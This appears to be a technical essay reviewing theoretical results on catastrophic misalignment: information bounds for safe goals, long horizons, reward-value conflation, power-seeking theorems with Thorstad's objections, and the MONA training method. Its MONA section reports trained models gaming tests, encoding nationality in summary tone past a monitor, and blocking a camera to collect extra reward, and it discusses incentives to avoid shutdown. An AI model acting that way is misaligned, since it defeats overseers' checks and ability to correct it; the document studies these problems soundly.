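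The outcome chosen under this plan may turn out to be impossible. All the remaining outcomes would then have the same score, leaving no basis for choosing among them. To be safe, the designer would need to list a second outcome in case the first was out of reach, a third in case both were, and so on. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund and colleagues calculate a minimum for how much information such a goal must contain.

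### Competence in pursuit of the wrong goal

The model has a set of possible outcomes and a set of policies. The environment determines the probability of each outcome under each policy. The true objective, r\*, gives every outcome a value between −1 and 1, and the proxy, r̂, is the designer's imperfect version of it. The designer writes the proxy without knowing which environment the agent will face. The agent then learns the environment perfectly and chooses the policy with the highest expected proxy score, using a fixed order to break ties. The model treats the true objective and the environment as random, so the values below are averages over both.

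The two reference points in Marklund and colleagues' definition of catastrophe are averages of this kind. The upper one, V₀, is the best expected value an uninformed policy can achieve. Such a policy is useless but harmless. They call V₀ the contemporary value and treat it as the value of the world before anyone deploys the agent.

The lower one is the primordial value, V̄, which is the best expected value that the fully informed agent can achieve by maximising an uninformed goal. The standard deviation of the resulting true value is σ̄. The safety threshold t can be any number from V̄ + σ̄/2 up to V₀.

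The definition is useful only if V̄ is much lower than V₀. Marklund and colleagues have in mind environments where the vast majority of outcomes are worth close to zero and the current world is worth much more. Maximising an arbitrary goal then tends to replace the current world with one worth almost nothing. They also assume that V̄ isn't negative, to simplify the mathematics.

### How much information a safe goal needs

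In the main theorem, information means the mutual information between the true objective and the proxy, which is the number of bits someone would learn about the true objective by examining the proxy. The designer has to supply at least this much data, because if the agent builds the proxy from a message of k bits, the mutual information can't be more than k. For example, a person who reports which of two outcomes is better supplies at most one bit.

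The theorem also requires a measure of how easily the agent can bring about an outcome. An outcome's attainability is the highest probability with which any policy can produce it, given full knowledge of the environment. Its expected attainability is the average of this probability over the environments the agent might face. In what follows, p is the highest expected attainability of any outcome, and b is V̄ + σ̄/2, the lower end of the range for the threshold.

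Theorem 1 assumes that the true values of different outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, and that the true objective is independent of what the agent is able to bring about. If the agent's expected value is at least t, then

information in the proxy ≥ D(t ‖ b) / p

where D(t ‖ b) = t·log₂(t/b) + (1 − t)·log₂((1 − t)/(1 − b)).

D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how different two probabilities are. It is zero when t = b and grows as b shrinks towards zero.

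Marklund and colleagues explain the theorem using a toy case, illustrated here with made-up numbers. Suppose each outcome has a 1/1,000 probability of being safe. Safe outcomes have a value of 1, and all others have a value of 0. Each outcome also has a 1/1,000 probability of being attainable, whether or not it is safe. We can get the same probabilities by giving every outcome a random label from 1 to 1,000, drawing one label at random, and making only the outcomes with that label attainable. This makes the proof much simpler.

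The designer has to write the goal before anybody draws the label. The agent then chooses the outcome with the highest proxy score among those with that label. There are 1,000 labels, so the agent might choose any of 1,000 outcomes, and its expected value is the share of these that are safe. If the proxy carried no information about the true objective, about one of the 1,000 would be safe.

Suppose the designer wants half of the choices to be safe. Raising the chance of a safe choice from 0.001 to 0.5 takes at least D(0.5 ‖ 0.001) bits for each label, which is about 4. Outcomes with different labels have independent values, so information about one label's outcomes doesn't help with another's, and the total for all the labels is about 4,000 bits. Using more bits on some labels and fewer on others doesn't reduce the total needed.

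The designer could achieve this by listing safe outcomes in order of preference. A list of 693 outcomes has a 50 per cent chance of including at least one that is attainable. Roughly one outcome in a thousand is safe, so each entry takes about 11.4 bits to specify and the whole list takes about 7,900 bits, only about twice the minimum.

In the toy case, choosing a policy at random can be much better than maximising the wrong goal. Each policy is safe with some probability greater than 0.001, say 0.6. The first safe policy leads to the first attainable safe outcome, the second to the second, and so on, and the unsafe policies lead to the unsafe outcomes in the same way. A policy chosen at random has an expected value of 0.6. An agent with an arbitrary goal seeks a particular outcome and finds whichever policy leads to it, so its expected value is only 0.001.

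The formula reflects two difficulties for the designer. D(t ‖ b) reflects how hard it is to find a safe outcome. When b is very small, D(t ‖ b) is roughly t times log₂(1/b), and in a simple example Marklund and colleagues show that log₂(1/b) is about the number of bits needed to identify one safe outcome. Dividing by p reflects the need for alternatives when an outcome may be unattainable. If each outcome is attainable only one time in a thousand, the designer needs roughly a thousand alternatives.

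### Is the requirement prohibitive?

Marklund and colleagues conclude that the designer would need a prohibitive amount of information. For their coding agent, an outcome is a complete record of future prompts, data and logs. They suggest that specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and that a contingency plan might need millions or billions of outcomes. But they don't put numbers into the formula.

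The following numbers are illustrative and don't come from the paper. With a threshold of t = 0.5 and a lower limit of b = 0.001, D is about 3.98 bits. If the most attainable outcome has an expected attainability of one in a million, the minimum is about 4 million bits, or roughly half a megabyte. The table shows how this changes with p and b.

| Highest expected attainability, p | Minimum if b = 0.001 | Minimum if b = 0.000001 |
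|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 40 bits | 90 bits |
| 1 in a million | 0.5 megabytes | 1.1 megabytes |
| 1 in a billion | 0.5 gigabytes | 1.1 gigabytes |
| 1 in 10¹⁵ | 500 terabytes | 1,100 terabytes |

Half a megabyte is about the size of a novel in plain text. If the designer collected all of it from choices between pairs of outcomes, people would have to make at least 4 million choices, which is a lot of work but not prohibitive. A reward model with ten billion 16-bit parameters takes up 20 gigabytes, so it would have room even for half a gigabyte of information.

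Five hundred terabytes would be prohibitive. Thirty trillion tokens, the word fragments that language models learn from, take up only about 60 terabytes at 2 bytes each, and most of that text would contain little information about what people value. The conclusion therefore depends heavily on attainability. The minimum grows a thousandfold if p is a thousand times smaller, but only about doubles if b shrinks by the same factor.

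The suggestion that each outcome might need terabytes is also doubtful. D depends on how rare safe outcomes are, not on how long their descriptions are. If one record in a thousand is safe, a designer can identify a safe one with about ten bits, even if each record is a terabyte long. For D to be as large as a terabyte at t = 0.5, b would need nearly five trillion zeros after the decimal point. Safe records could be that rare if the possible records included every string of characters, since almost all of those are gibberish. But a short rule could then exclude the gibberish, and the theorem rules out short rules by assuming that values are independent.

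These figures are minimums, so supplying half a megabyte wouldn't guarantee safety. The theorem also shows how badly things go when the proxy contains too little information. With p at one in a million and b at 0.001, a proxy with only 400,000 bits can't achieve an expected value above about 0.08. If the world without the agent is worth 0.6, that is a loss of almost nine-tenths of the difference between 0.6 and b. So when its assumptions hold and attainability is low, the theorem supports the conclusion that the result is catastrophic and not merely disappointing.

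### The assumptions about the agent and its environment

The model assumes an agent that knows the environment perfectly and an unusually ignorant designer, who writes the goal without learning anything about which outcomes are attainable. If the designer in the toy case knew which label had been drawn, the goal would only need to specify one safe outcome with that label, which would take about 11 bits instead of thousands.

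Real designers are somewhere in between. The engineers of an electricity grid know a lot about what can happen to it, but they can't foresee every trick a very capable agent might discover. Real agents don't know their environment perfectly either. An agent that knows less should behave more like the harmless uninformed policy. Marklund and colleagues have a separate theorem about agents under weaker optimisation pressure. They also leave open whether a system whose parameters are fixed after training would pursue such a goal at all.

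The assumption that attainable outcomes are unrelated to what people value is only about the range of outcomes the agent can choose from. Policies can still be related to value. In the toy case, most policies lead to safe outcomes even though most attainable outcomes are unsafe. But a perfectly informed maximiser picks the outcome that best meets its goal, however few policies lead to it.

*A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, by the same researchers (Marklund and colleagues), provides good grounds to doubt this assumption. It gives three reasons why the course of the world without the agent contains information about human preferences. People have already changed the world to suit themselves, they continue to do so, and evolution has adapted their preferences to the world. For example, people want the oxygen that the atmosphere contains, though nobody chose its level.

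Any agent has to start from this world, so over a short period almost every outcome it can bring about will still include breathable air, houses and roads. The attainable outcomes are therefore far from a random sample of all conceivable ones. Treating them as a random sample becomes more plausible for an agent with enough time and power to rearrange everything, but greater power also raises attainability, which lowers the minimum. If the agent could bring about any outcome with certainty, p would be 1, and the minimum with t = 0.5 and b = 0.001 would be 4 bits.

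Attainability can remain low even for a very powerful agent if outcomes include details that it can't control. Suppose a record of the future includes the results of 50 coin tosses. No policy can produce any particular record with a probability greater than about one in 10¹⁵, so with the numbers above, the minimum would be at least 500 terabytes. The minimum is this large because the theorem assigns every combination of heads and tails its own independent value, even though nobody cares how the coins land.

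### Learning about one outcome from another

The assumption that values are independent is the most restrictive. If it were true, learning that a blackout on Monday was bad would be no evidence that a blackout on Tuesday would be bad. Nobody could state a general rule about what they wanted, and no amount of training would help a system with outcomes that weren't in its data.

People's preferences clearly have more structure than this, and structure can reduce the requirement enormously. If the designer knew that the true objective was one of a million candidates, 20 bits would be enough to specify it exactly, however many outcomes there were and however hard each was to attain. In *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*, Marklund and colleagues themselves assume that a person with enough time could in principle specify their own preferences. If that specification fitted into a gigabyte,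 a gigabyte would be enough for a perfect goal. Finding the right gigabyte might still be very hard, but the designer wouldn't have to supply an astronomical amount of data.

Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation of Theorem 1 and respond with Theorem 2. They divide the outcomes into clusters and assume that outcomes in the same cluster have the same true value and that the values of different clusters are independent. An agent that learns the value of one outcome therefore knows the value of every outcome in its cluster. The formula is the same, except that p is now the highest expected attainability of any cluster, where attaining a cluster means bringing about any of the outcomes in it.

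Records that differ only in how the coins land can all go into one cluster, and the agent can attain that cluster without controlling the coins. Theorem 2 therefore doesn't require the designer to supply information about details that don't matter.

Marklund and colleagues nevertheless argue that generalisation is unlikely to solve the problem. They consider an environment without chance, in which every policy leads to exactly one outcome, and suppose that similar outcomes are attainable in the same circumstances, so the agent can bring about either every outcome in a cluster or none of them. The cluster is then no more attainable than a single outcome, so grouping the outcomes doesn't reduce the minimum.

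The minimum depends heavily on this assumption. Suppose instead that every cluster contains a million outcomes, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being attainable, independently of the others. The chance that the agent can bring about at least one outcome in a given cluster is then about 63 per cent. With t = 0.5 and b = 0.001, the minimum falls from 4 million bits to about 6.

The coding agent seems closer to this second case. Two records of its future may be equally good and differ only in which of two users sent a request first. In an environment without chance, the order of the requests is already fixed, even if the designer doesn't know it, so at most one of the two records is attainable. Putting both in the same cluster gives the agent two chances to attain an outcome in that cluster. But some equally good outcomes may all depend on the same technical breakthrough, so the agent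 can attain either all of them or none.

Theorem 2 also leaves out any learning from one cluster to another. A designer who finds that people dislike blackouts in one cluster learns nothing about blackouts in the next, unless the two clusters are the same. Marklund and colleagues leave less extreme kinds of generalisation to future work. Until someone analyses these, the theorems give a reason to worry about goals whose true values follow no learnable pattern, but they don't establish that specifying human preferences requires a prohibitive amount of information.

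## Rewards added up over long horizons

The goals in the theorems so far score a whole state or outcome once. Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error, adds up a reward for each step. Over a long time, this could strengthen the catastrophe argument in two ways. It can make a step that lowers reward now worth taking for gains much later, and it can count the same small error in the reward again at every step.

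### Discounting and the horizon

With a discount factor of γ, an agent that earns 1 at every step has a return of 1 + γ + γ² + … = 1/(1 − γ). *General Discounting versus Average Reward* (Hutter, 2006) calls this number the quasi-horizon. It also defines an effective horizon as the number of steps after which only half of the total weight remains, about ln 2 / ln(1/γ). Hutter notes that an agent with γ = 0.95 won't plan more than about 10 to 20 steps ahead.

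Suppose an agent can take an action, such as buying a machine, that lowers its reward by 50 now and raises it by 1 at every later time step, forever. With discount factor γ, the extra rewards are worth γ + γ² + … = γ/(1 − γ).

| Discount factor γ | Quasi-horizon | Effective horizon | Value of 1 extra per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 steps | 7 steps | 9 |
| 0.95 | 20 steps | 14 steps | 19 |
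| 0.99 | 100 steps | 69 steps | 99 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 steps | 693 steps | 999 |

At γ = 0.9, the agent would give up 50 units of reward for later rewards worth 9, so it declines. At γ = 0.99, those later rewards are worth 99, so it accepts. The break-even point is γ = 50/51, or about 0.98. The two agents have the same reward function and abilities, and differ only in how heavily they discount later rewards.

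An agent usually needs money, equipment or influence before it can change the world drastically, and acquiring these takes time and resources. With a short horizon, this preparation often isn't worthwhile, even for an agent that is capable of it.

### A long horizon without a sum

The incentive to invest comes from the long horizon, not from adding up rewards. Suppose an agent is scored only on the final state, getting 1 if a bridge is standing after T steps and 0 if not. The bridge takes 100 units of material and no time to build. The agent has 60 units and can spend 50 of them on a machine that produces one unit per step.

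The agent never has enough material without the machine. With it, the agent has 20 units after 10 steps, which is too few, and 110 after 100 steps, which is more than enough. So an agent with a deadline of 100 steps buys the machine, even though it gets no reward before the deadline and its goal doesn't add up rewards over time. The agent with γ = 0.9 in the earlier example does add up its rewards, but it declines to invest.

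A designer therefore can't remove this incentive just by replacing a sum of rewards with a utility function over final states. If the final state is far enough away, early sacrifices that make it easier to reach are still worthwhile.

### How errors add up

The other worry was that a small error in the reward might add up when the agent collects it repeatedly. If a state's reward is too high by 0.1 and the agent can stay there forever, the error adds 1 to the return at γ = 0.9 and 10 at γ = 0.99.

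But true rewards add up as well, so the earlier guarantee for a proxy with a limited largest error also holds for the average reward per step, where the loss is at most twice that error. The error does little damage if it is small compared with the average reward the agent can get. If it is small compared with the largest reward in the environment but large compared with that average, the guarantee is of little use.

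Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025) construct such a case in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*. They distinguish terminal goals, which people want for their own sake, from instrumental goals, which people want only as a means to something else. Their proxy gives some reward for an instrumental goal.

### A world with three states

The agent spends most of its time in a common state, where the reward is 0. At each step it can try to leave, and each attempt has a small probability ε of taking it to the instrumental goal, where the true reward is −1. From there, it can move on to the terminal goal, which has a large reward M and leads straight back to the common state. Or it can stay at the instrumental goal indefinitely, losing 1 at every step.

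As an illustration, let ε be 0.01 and M be 1,000. A round trip through all three states takes 102 steps on average and earns 999, or about 9.8 per step, which is the best the agent can do.

Suppose the proxy is correct except that it gives the instrumental goal a reward of 50, which is M/20. Staying there earns a proxy reward of 50 per step, whereas the round trip earns only about 10.3 per step because the agent spends so long in the common state. An agent that maximises its average proxy reward therefore stays at the instrumental goal for ever, and its true reward is −1 per step.

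Marklund and colleagues use the average reward over unlimited time, so nothing is discounted. With discounting, the outcome depends on the horizon. For an agent at the instrumental goal, the proxy returns in this example are:

| | Staying for ever | Moving on and repeating the round trip |
|---|---|---|
| γ = 0.9 | 500 | about 1,020 |
| γ = 0.99 | 5,000 | about 2,030 |

Both agents have the same error in their reward, but the agent with the shorter horizon moves on to the terminal goal, as people would want, while the far-sighted agent gets stuck.

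### How small is the error?

To measure the error, Marklund and colleagues use the value V\* of each state, which reflects the future rewards that an optimal policy would earn from there. A proxy conflates reward with value to degree β if, apart from its scale and a constant, it equals

(1 − β)·r + β·V\*

where r is the true reward. In the example, the value of the instrumental goal is about 979 higher than that of the common state, because the terminal goal is just one step away. Mixing in even 10 per cent of value therefore gives the instrumental goal a reward of nearly 100.

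Their main theorem is that for any minimum degree of conflation β, however slight, a maximiser of the proxy ends up with −1 per step if M is large enough and ε is small enough. The proof requires ε to be below β/3 and M to be above 9/β², which means ε below 1/30 and M above 900 for a degree of 10 per cent, and ε below 1/300 and M above 90,000 for 1 per cent. These conditions are sufficient but not necessary. With ε = 0.01 and M = 1,000, for example, a degree of about 1.1 per cent is enough.

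Whether such an error is small depends on what it is compared with. In the example, the agent gets stuck once the proxy reward for the instrumental goal exceeds about 9.9, an error of 10.9. A designer could easily overlook this error because it is roughly 1 per cent of the largest reward, but it is more than the 9.8 per step that the best policy earns. The loss is 10.8 per step, slightly less than the error, so the theorem is consistent with the guarantee above.

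Marklund and colleagues call the result severe misalignment because no policy in this world has a lower average reward. An idle agent would stay in the common state and earn 0, so the outcome is also worse than idling, but only by 1 per step, about a tenth of the gain the agent misses. Whether it would be a catastrophe depends on what a reward of −1 represents.

### When people reward progress

For a small error to be severe, states with a high reward must be hard to visit often, and another state must be valuable as a step towards them, easy to stay in, and much worse than average in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove their theorem only for the three-state world and leave a general version to future work.

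They do give examples with both features. In the video game Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. In a 2018 experiment by Ibarz and co-authors, an agent with a learned reward function climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Finishing the level would have ended the game, so the agent could have collected that reward only once. Another example is a hypothetical AI therapist for patients with obsessive-compulsive disorder. If the therapist earned reward each time a patient resisted a compulsion for a minute, it could earn more by repeating the one-minute exercise for ever than by curing the patient, who would then leave.

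Rewards of this kind arise easily when a system learns them from human choices. Van Roy's lecture notes *Reward Learning* (2025) give the example of a robot on a grid with treasure in one corner. Someone watches two short clips in which the robot doesn't reach the treasure, and prefers the one where it gets closer. The standard learning method assumes that people compare only the rewards earned within each clip, so to explain the choice it has to give the squares near the treasure their own reward.

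Marklund and colleagues prove that the conflation of reward with value can be complete. They assume that people judge a clip by its rewards plus the value of the state where it ends. Given unlimited comparisons between single moves that link all the states, the standard method learns V\* itself, apart from a constant. With that reward and ε = 0.01, the agent in the three-state world gets stuck whenever M exceeds about 1.01. With longer clips, the method learns a mixture of reward and value.

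Rewarding progress isn't always harmful. A method that Ng and co-authors published in 1999 subtracts reward when an agent moves away from the goal and adds reward when it moves closer, so the agent gains nothing by going round in circles. The method leaves people's preferences among policies unchanged. But a designer has to apply it deliberately, and it doesn't correct a reward that already includes value picked up from human choices.

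### Keeping options open

The investment example rests on the assumption that one step increases all later rewards. In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) ask which actions are worthwhile for many different reward functions. They fix an environment, vary the reward function, and count how often each action is optimal. They don't compare a proxy with a true objective.

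Their small example has eight states. From the start, the agent can go left into one room, go right into another, or enter a terminal state that represents shutdown, which it can never leave. Each room has an entrance and two further states. In the right room, the agent can stay in either of those two states or switch between them. In the left room, it can stay in only one of them and can visit the other at most every other step. It can't return to the start from either room.

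Permuting a reward function means assigning the same list of rewards to different states. If one of eight states has a reward of 10, another has 8, and the other six have 0, there are 8 × 7 = 56 ways to assign these rewards. The table counts how often each first move is best across these assignments, for an agent with γ very close to 1 and for one that considers only the next state.

| Best first move | γ very close to 1 | Next state only |
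|---|---|---|
| Shut down | 11 | 12 |
| Go left | 20 | 12 |
| Go right | 25 | 12 |
| Tie | 0 | 20 |

The agent that looks only one step ahead has no tendency to avoid shutdown, because shutdown is one of three possible next states and is as likely as the others to have the highest reward. The far-sighted agent mostly avoids shutdown, because its reward over a long horizon depends on where it can remain, and shutdown gives it only one long-run option while the rooms give it several. The room on the right does better than the one on the left because the agent can stay permanently in either of that room's inner states.

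In a larger environment, the imbalance can be much greater. Suppose an agent can choose to stay in any one of 1,000 states, all with different rewards, and one of those states is shutdown. Shutdown is then best in only one of every 1,000 permutations of those rewards. Turner and colleagues apply this reasoning to Pac-Man, where losing leads to a single "game over" state and the other moves leave thousands of long-run options open.

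### What "most reward functions" means

The proof pairs each reward function for which going left is better than going right with one for which going right is better. The second function comes from swapping the rewards of the left-hand states with those of their counterparts on the right. This makes going right better because everything the agent could do on the left has a copy on the right. Different reward functions have different partners, so the permutations that favour left can't outnumber those that favour right.

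"Most" here means that, for any reward function or any probability distribution over reward functions, at least as many of its permutations favour the larger set of options as favour the smaller one. The two numbers can be equal. For example, if the reward is 1 in a single state and 0 everywhere else, three permutations favour each room. The count also treats every permutation equally, however strange the goal it represents, and isn't an estimate of how often engineers would choose each one.

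Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as the average return an agent could get from there across a range of reward functions, leaving out the reward for the state itself and rescaling the result. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, the power of the shutdown state is 1/2, because the agent gets a single draw. The power of the room on the right is 2/3, the average of the better of two draws. The power of the left-hand state where the agent can stay is about 0.58 when γ is close to 1. An action counts as power-seeking if it leads to states with more power, even if the agent gains no control over people.

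The theorem shows that an incentive exists, not that it leads to loss or catastrophe. An agent with a perfect reward function could avoid shutdown to keep helping people. Turner and colleagues only conjecture that optimal agents would accumulate resources to the detriment of others. They also caution that their results don't prove that superintelligent systems will seek power, since trained systems are rarely optimal and the theorem applies to fully observable environments with finitely many states. Turner and Tadepalli later extended the argument to systems that don't maximise.

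### Thorstad's objections

In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that results like this give little support to the fear that AI systems will permanently disempower humanity. One reason is that an agent can find power useful without being willing to sacrifice everything else it values for it. Thorstad writes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare.

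Avoiding shutdown also does not imply disempowering people. Keeping options open might even favour leaving people in charge of their own lives, since a world without people offers fewer agents to interact with. An agent whose reward function favours shutdown above everything else will shut itself down, which is consistent with the theorem.

A defender can accept all this and use the theorem for a narrower purpose. The catastrophe argument assumes that the proxy stays fixed while the system runs. If an agent resists shutdown, people can't easily replace a bad proxy once they notice the damage. Thorstad himself regards shutdown avoidance as part of the answer to the objection that people could switch off a dangerous system. But the defender then needs another argument that the proxy is bad.

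Thorstad's objection to the counting is more serious. Designers don't pick a permutation at random. Suppose somebody has to choose between helping an old lady, mugging her, insulting her and murdering her. Most permutations of the correct moral values among these options favour something other than helping, but that gives no reason to expect a reasonably moral person to harm her. Turner and colleagues concede that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but reply that avoiding the dangerous permutations may still be hard. Thorstad answers that this claim needs its own argument.

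The theorem on how much information a safe goal needs is one attempt at such an argument, though it relies on strong independence assumptions. Another is the three-state world, where a particular mistake that designers are likely to make happens to keep the agent in a state from which it can go on collecting reward. Neither result depends on random permutations.

Thorstad also shows that the count depends on how the modeller represents shutdown. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states, such as counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If there are 1,000 long-run options outside Dreamland and 9,000 inside, nine out of ten permutations put the highest reward inside. By the same reasoning as before, most reward functions would send the agent there.

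He presents this as a dilemma. If a sophisticated agent would regard all the states of Dreamland as more or less the same, then its behaviour depends on how it evaluates states, so counting them doesn't predict what it will do. If the agent would enter Dreamland, then engineers have a simple technical fix.

One could reply to the second half that Dreamland would have to run on real computers, which need power and protection. An agent that planned to stay there for a very long time could have a reason to secure those computers first, which the diagram leaves out. The first half is harder to answer. The theorem counts two states as separate options even if no plausible goal would distinguish between them, so the size of the imbalance depends partly on the modeller's choices.

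Thorstad's remaining objection is that the models represent agents clever enough to overpower humanity as simply maximising a reward attached to states, with no room for moral reasons. Turner and Tadepalli conjecture that training a capable system on different reward functions would give it different internal goals, so the tendency would carry over. Thorstad replies that this goes well beyond what they have proved.

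The theorem is therefore much more informative about goals that nobody has shaped with shutdown in mind, such as an accidental by-product of training, than about goals that engineers have designed and tested with it in mind.

### Short horizons and an overseer's approval

If long horizons create the incentive to prepare and to avoid shutdown, one remedy is to shorten them, but a short horizon isn't safe in itself. In the reverse of the investment example, an action gains 50 now but loses 1 at every later step, for ever. The agent with γ = 0.99 refuses because it values the later losses at 99, while the agent with γ = 0.9 accepts because it values them at only 9. A short-sighted agent ignores distant harm as well as distant gains, and it is no use for tasks that require patience.

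Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) propose a training method that deals with both problems, called MONA ("Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval"). The agent maximises only the reward for its current step, as if γ were 0. That reward includes an approval score, which is an overseer's estimate of how useful the step will be for the future. In the original investment example, the agent would pay the 50 only if the overseer's approval was worth more than 50.

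The overseer must score the action without seeing what it leads to. A strategy that works for reasons the overseer doesn't understand therefore earns no extra approval, so training doesn't reinforce it. Farquhar and colleagues prove, in a formal model of incentives, that an ordinary reinforcement learner has an incentive to control all future states and rewards, while a MONA agent has an incentive to control only those of the current step.

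Approval resembles the value that caused the trouble in the three-state world. Suppose the proxy there is V\* itself, the case of complete conflation. Compared with the common state, the instrumental goal has a value of about 979 and the terminal goal about 990. A far-sighted agent stays at the instrumental goal because it gets 979 at every step there, but would average only about 19 per step on the round trip. A short-sighted agent that picks the best next state moves on to the terminal goal, as intended, because 990 is more than 979.

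### What the experiments found

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings, giving both methods the same rewards. Two of the settings used the language model Gemini 1.5 Flash on two-step tasks.

In the first task, the model wrote tests for a programming problem and then wrote code to pass them. Another language model scored the tests for correctness but not thoroughness. Under ordinary reinforcement learning, the model learned to write correct but very easy tests, and then code that passed them without solving the problem. Its measured reward was high, but its code did badly on a separate set of good tests. The model trained with MONA had a lower measured reward but did better on the good tests. It gained nothing from writing easy tests, because the reward for the later code didn't count towards the step in which it wrote the tests.

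In the second task, the model summarised a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the summary. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70 per cent of the time. The ordinary model learned to encode the nationality in the tone of its summary. It described the same finances more negatively for an English applicant than for a Welsh one, and its decisions were more accurate than should have been possible without knowing the nationality. A monitor that penalised any mention of nationality almost never flagged these summaries. When the researchers changed only the nationality, the ordinary model's performance fell sharply, while the MONA model's hardly changed.

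This isn't good evidence that the monitor drove the model to hide the information. In one run, the researchers accidentally *rewarded* mentions of nationality, and the model still hid it. They think the model was already reluctant to mention it before training.

The third setting was a small grid with two boxes, a hole and a camera. The agent earned 1 for each box it pushed into the hole and lost 0.01 at every step. The task was supposed to end when the camera detected the first box going in, but the agent could collect the reward for both boxes by blocking the camera's view. As with the investment in the earlier example, blocking the camera takes a few steps now and brings an extra reward later. Agents with a long horizon blocked the camera, while the MONA agent, with a horizon of one step, didn't.

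When Farquhar and colleagues added noise to the approval scores, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task at all. But even with a lot of noise, they could find a horizon long enough for the task but too short for the trick.

The results support the claim that shortening the horizon removes an incentive. They don't measure how well it prevents catastrophe, because the worst outcomes were bad code, biased loan decisions and an extra box in a hole. The researchers also designed the environments so that a multi-step trick would earn reward, and in the coding task they prompted the model to begin as a bad programmer.

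### What MONA gives up

A MONA agent will almost always earn less measured reward than an agent that maximises the whole return. Some of this loss is harmless, because part of the lost reward would have come from tricks. But the method also excludes good strategies that the overseer doesn't recognise. Farquhar and colleagues give the example of a move by AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, in its match against Lee Sedol. Expert observers thought the move was a mistake and understood only after the game that it was brilliant, so an overseer would probably not have approved it in advance.

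Basing the approval on results is an obvious way to recover some of the lost performance. In the loan task, the researchers tried letting a fixed copy of the model finish the job and using its outcome as the approval score. The model relearned the trick, writing summaries whose tone steered the fixed copy towards the right answer. Farquhar and colleagues describe a range of options. At one end, the overseer predicts how they would finish the task themselves, which is among the safest and most restrictive options. At the other end, the overseer waits for the real outcome, which is ordinary reinforcement learning.

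MONA also doesn't prevent tricks that take only one step. In the coding task, the model could still write code that recognises the test cases and returns the expected answers. It could also mislead the overseer about what an action will do. Designers therefore have to make each step small enough that someone can evaluate it and that it can't do unacceptable damage on its own. For a very capable system, that might mean very small steps. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend the method for current systems, for which they consider better monitoring an easier remedy.

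## Constant utility and rewards for shutting down

A shorter horizon weakens an agent's incentive to gather resources and avoid shutdown, but some goals seem to remove that incentive altogether. If every outcome has the same utility, an agent gains nothing by gathering resources. If an agent earns its reward by switching itself off, it has no obvious reason to keep people away from the switch. These trivial goals are the most obvious candidates for exceptions to the catastrophe argument, because it is hard to imagine them ending in disaster even though they have almost nothing in common with the true objective.

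### Constant utility and ties

Under a constant utility function, every policy is optimal. Doing nothing and flooding a city both get the highest possible score. A maximiser still has to choose a policy, so its behaviour depends entirely on its tie-breaking rule.

Marklund and colleagues use a model to calculate how much information a safe goal needs. In this model, the agent breaks ties between policies using a fixed list of every outcome that any policy could produce in any environment (strictly, a list of probability distributions over outcomes). It picks a tied policy whose outcome comes earliest on the list. With a constant proxy all policies tie, so the agent brings about the first outcome on the list that it can, exactly as it would if it ranked outcomes by their place on an arbitrary list.

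In this model, a constant proxy is catastrophic. It contains no information about the true objective, so its expected value can't exceed the primordial value V̄, the most an agent can achieve with any uninformed goal. In the toy case where one outcome in 1,000 is safe, the agent's expected value would be 0.001.

Suppose the agent instead broke ties by always choosing the first policy on a fixed list. It would follow the same policy in every environment, so its policy would be uninformed. In the toy case, its expected value would be 0.6, the same as for a policy chosen at random. The humanoid robot with an untrained neural network is such an agent.

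The definition of catastrophe depends on this choice. If the model broke ties by policy, a constant goal would be an uninformed goal that did no harm. V̄ would then be about as high as V₀, the value of the best uninformed policy, leaving no room for a safety threshold between them.

Breaking ties by outcome would be odd for a real system, because it would have to study its environment and work hard for a result that its goal doesn't favour. Training a neural network on a constant reward doesn't push it in any consistent direction, since no behaviour earns more than any other, so the network roughly keeps the behaviour it started with. That behaviour is harmless if the network was untrained. Otherwise, whether it is harmless depends on the earlier training.

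Cross and colleagues don't fix a tie-breaking rule, and they call a goal catastrophic only if every optimiser causes harm. A constant goal doesn't meet this definition. Its expected score can't be raised, so an optimiser that leaves the world unchanged meets all four of their conditions. The optimiser from the railway example does this because it multiplies every probability by the same number, which the rescaling cancels. If the four states of the junction are equally likely at first, expected human value stays at 0.5 however large the optimising power k becomes.

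But an optimiser that always made the trains crash would meet the same four conditions. The label doesn't apply to the constant goal because harm isn't guaranteed, but this is much weaker than a guarantee of safety.

The utility also has to be exactly constant, because a maximiser responds to the order of the scores, not the size of the differences. If a rounding error gives one outcome a billionth more than the rest, a perfect maximiser will pursue that outcome just as it would if the difference were huge. Weaker optimisers are much less sensitive to such small errors. With a million equally likely states, the optimiser from the railway example would need a k of about 14 billion before the favoured state became as likely as all the others combined.

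### When two reward functions never disagree

A constant reward is also a special case in the theory of reward hacking. In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) ask when a system could safely improve its proxy return without knowing how far or by what route it will improve. They call two reward functions hackable, relative to a set of policies, if the functions rank some two policies in the set in opposite orders. If no such pair exists, the functions are unhackable, even if one function ranks two policies equally and the other does not. Switching to a policy in the set with a higher proxy return then never lowers the true return.

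Their example is a robot that cleans some or all of three rooms and earns a separate reward for each. The table gives the rewards for the attic, bedroom and kitchen, in that order, for a robot that never chooses at random.

| True rewards | Proxy rewards | Hackable? |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 0 | No |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 0, 0 | Yes: the proxy favours the attic over the other two rooms together |
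| 1, 1.5, 2 | 1, 1, 1 | No |
| 1, 1.5, 3 | 1, 1, 1 | Yes: the proxy favours the attic and bedroom over the kitchen |

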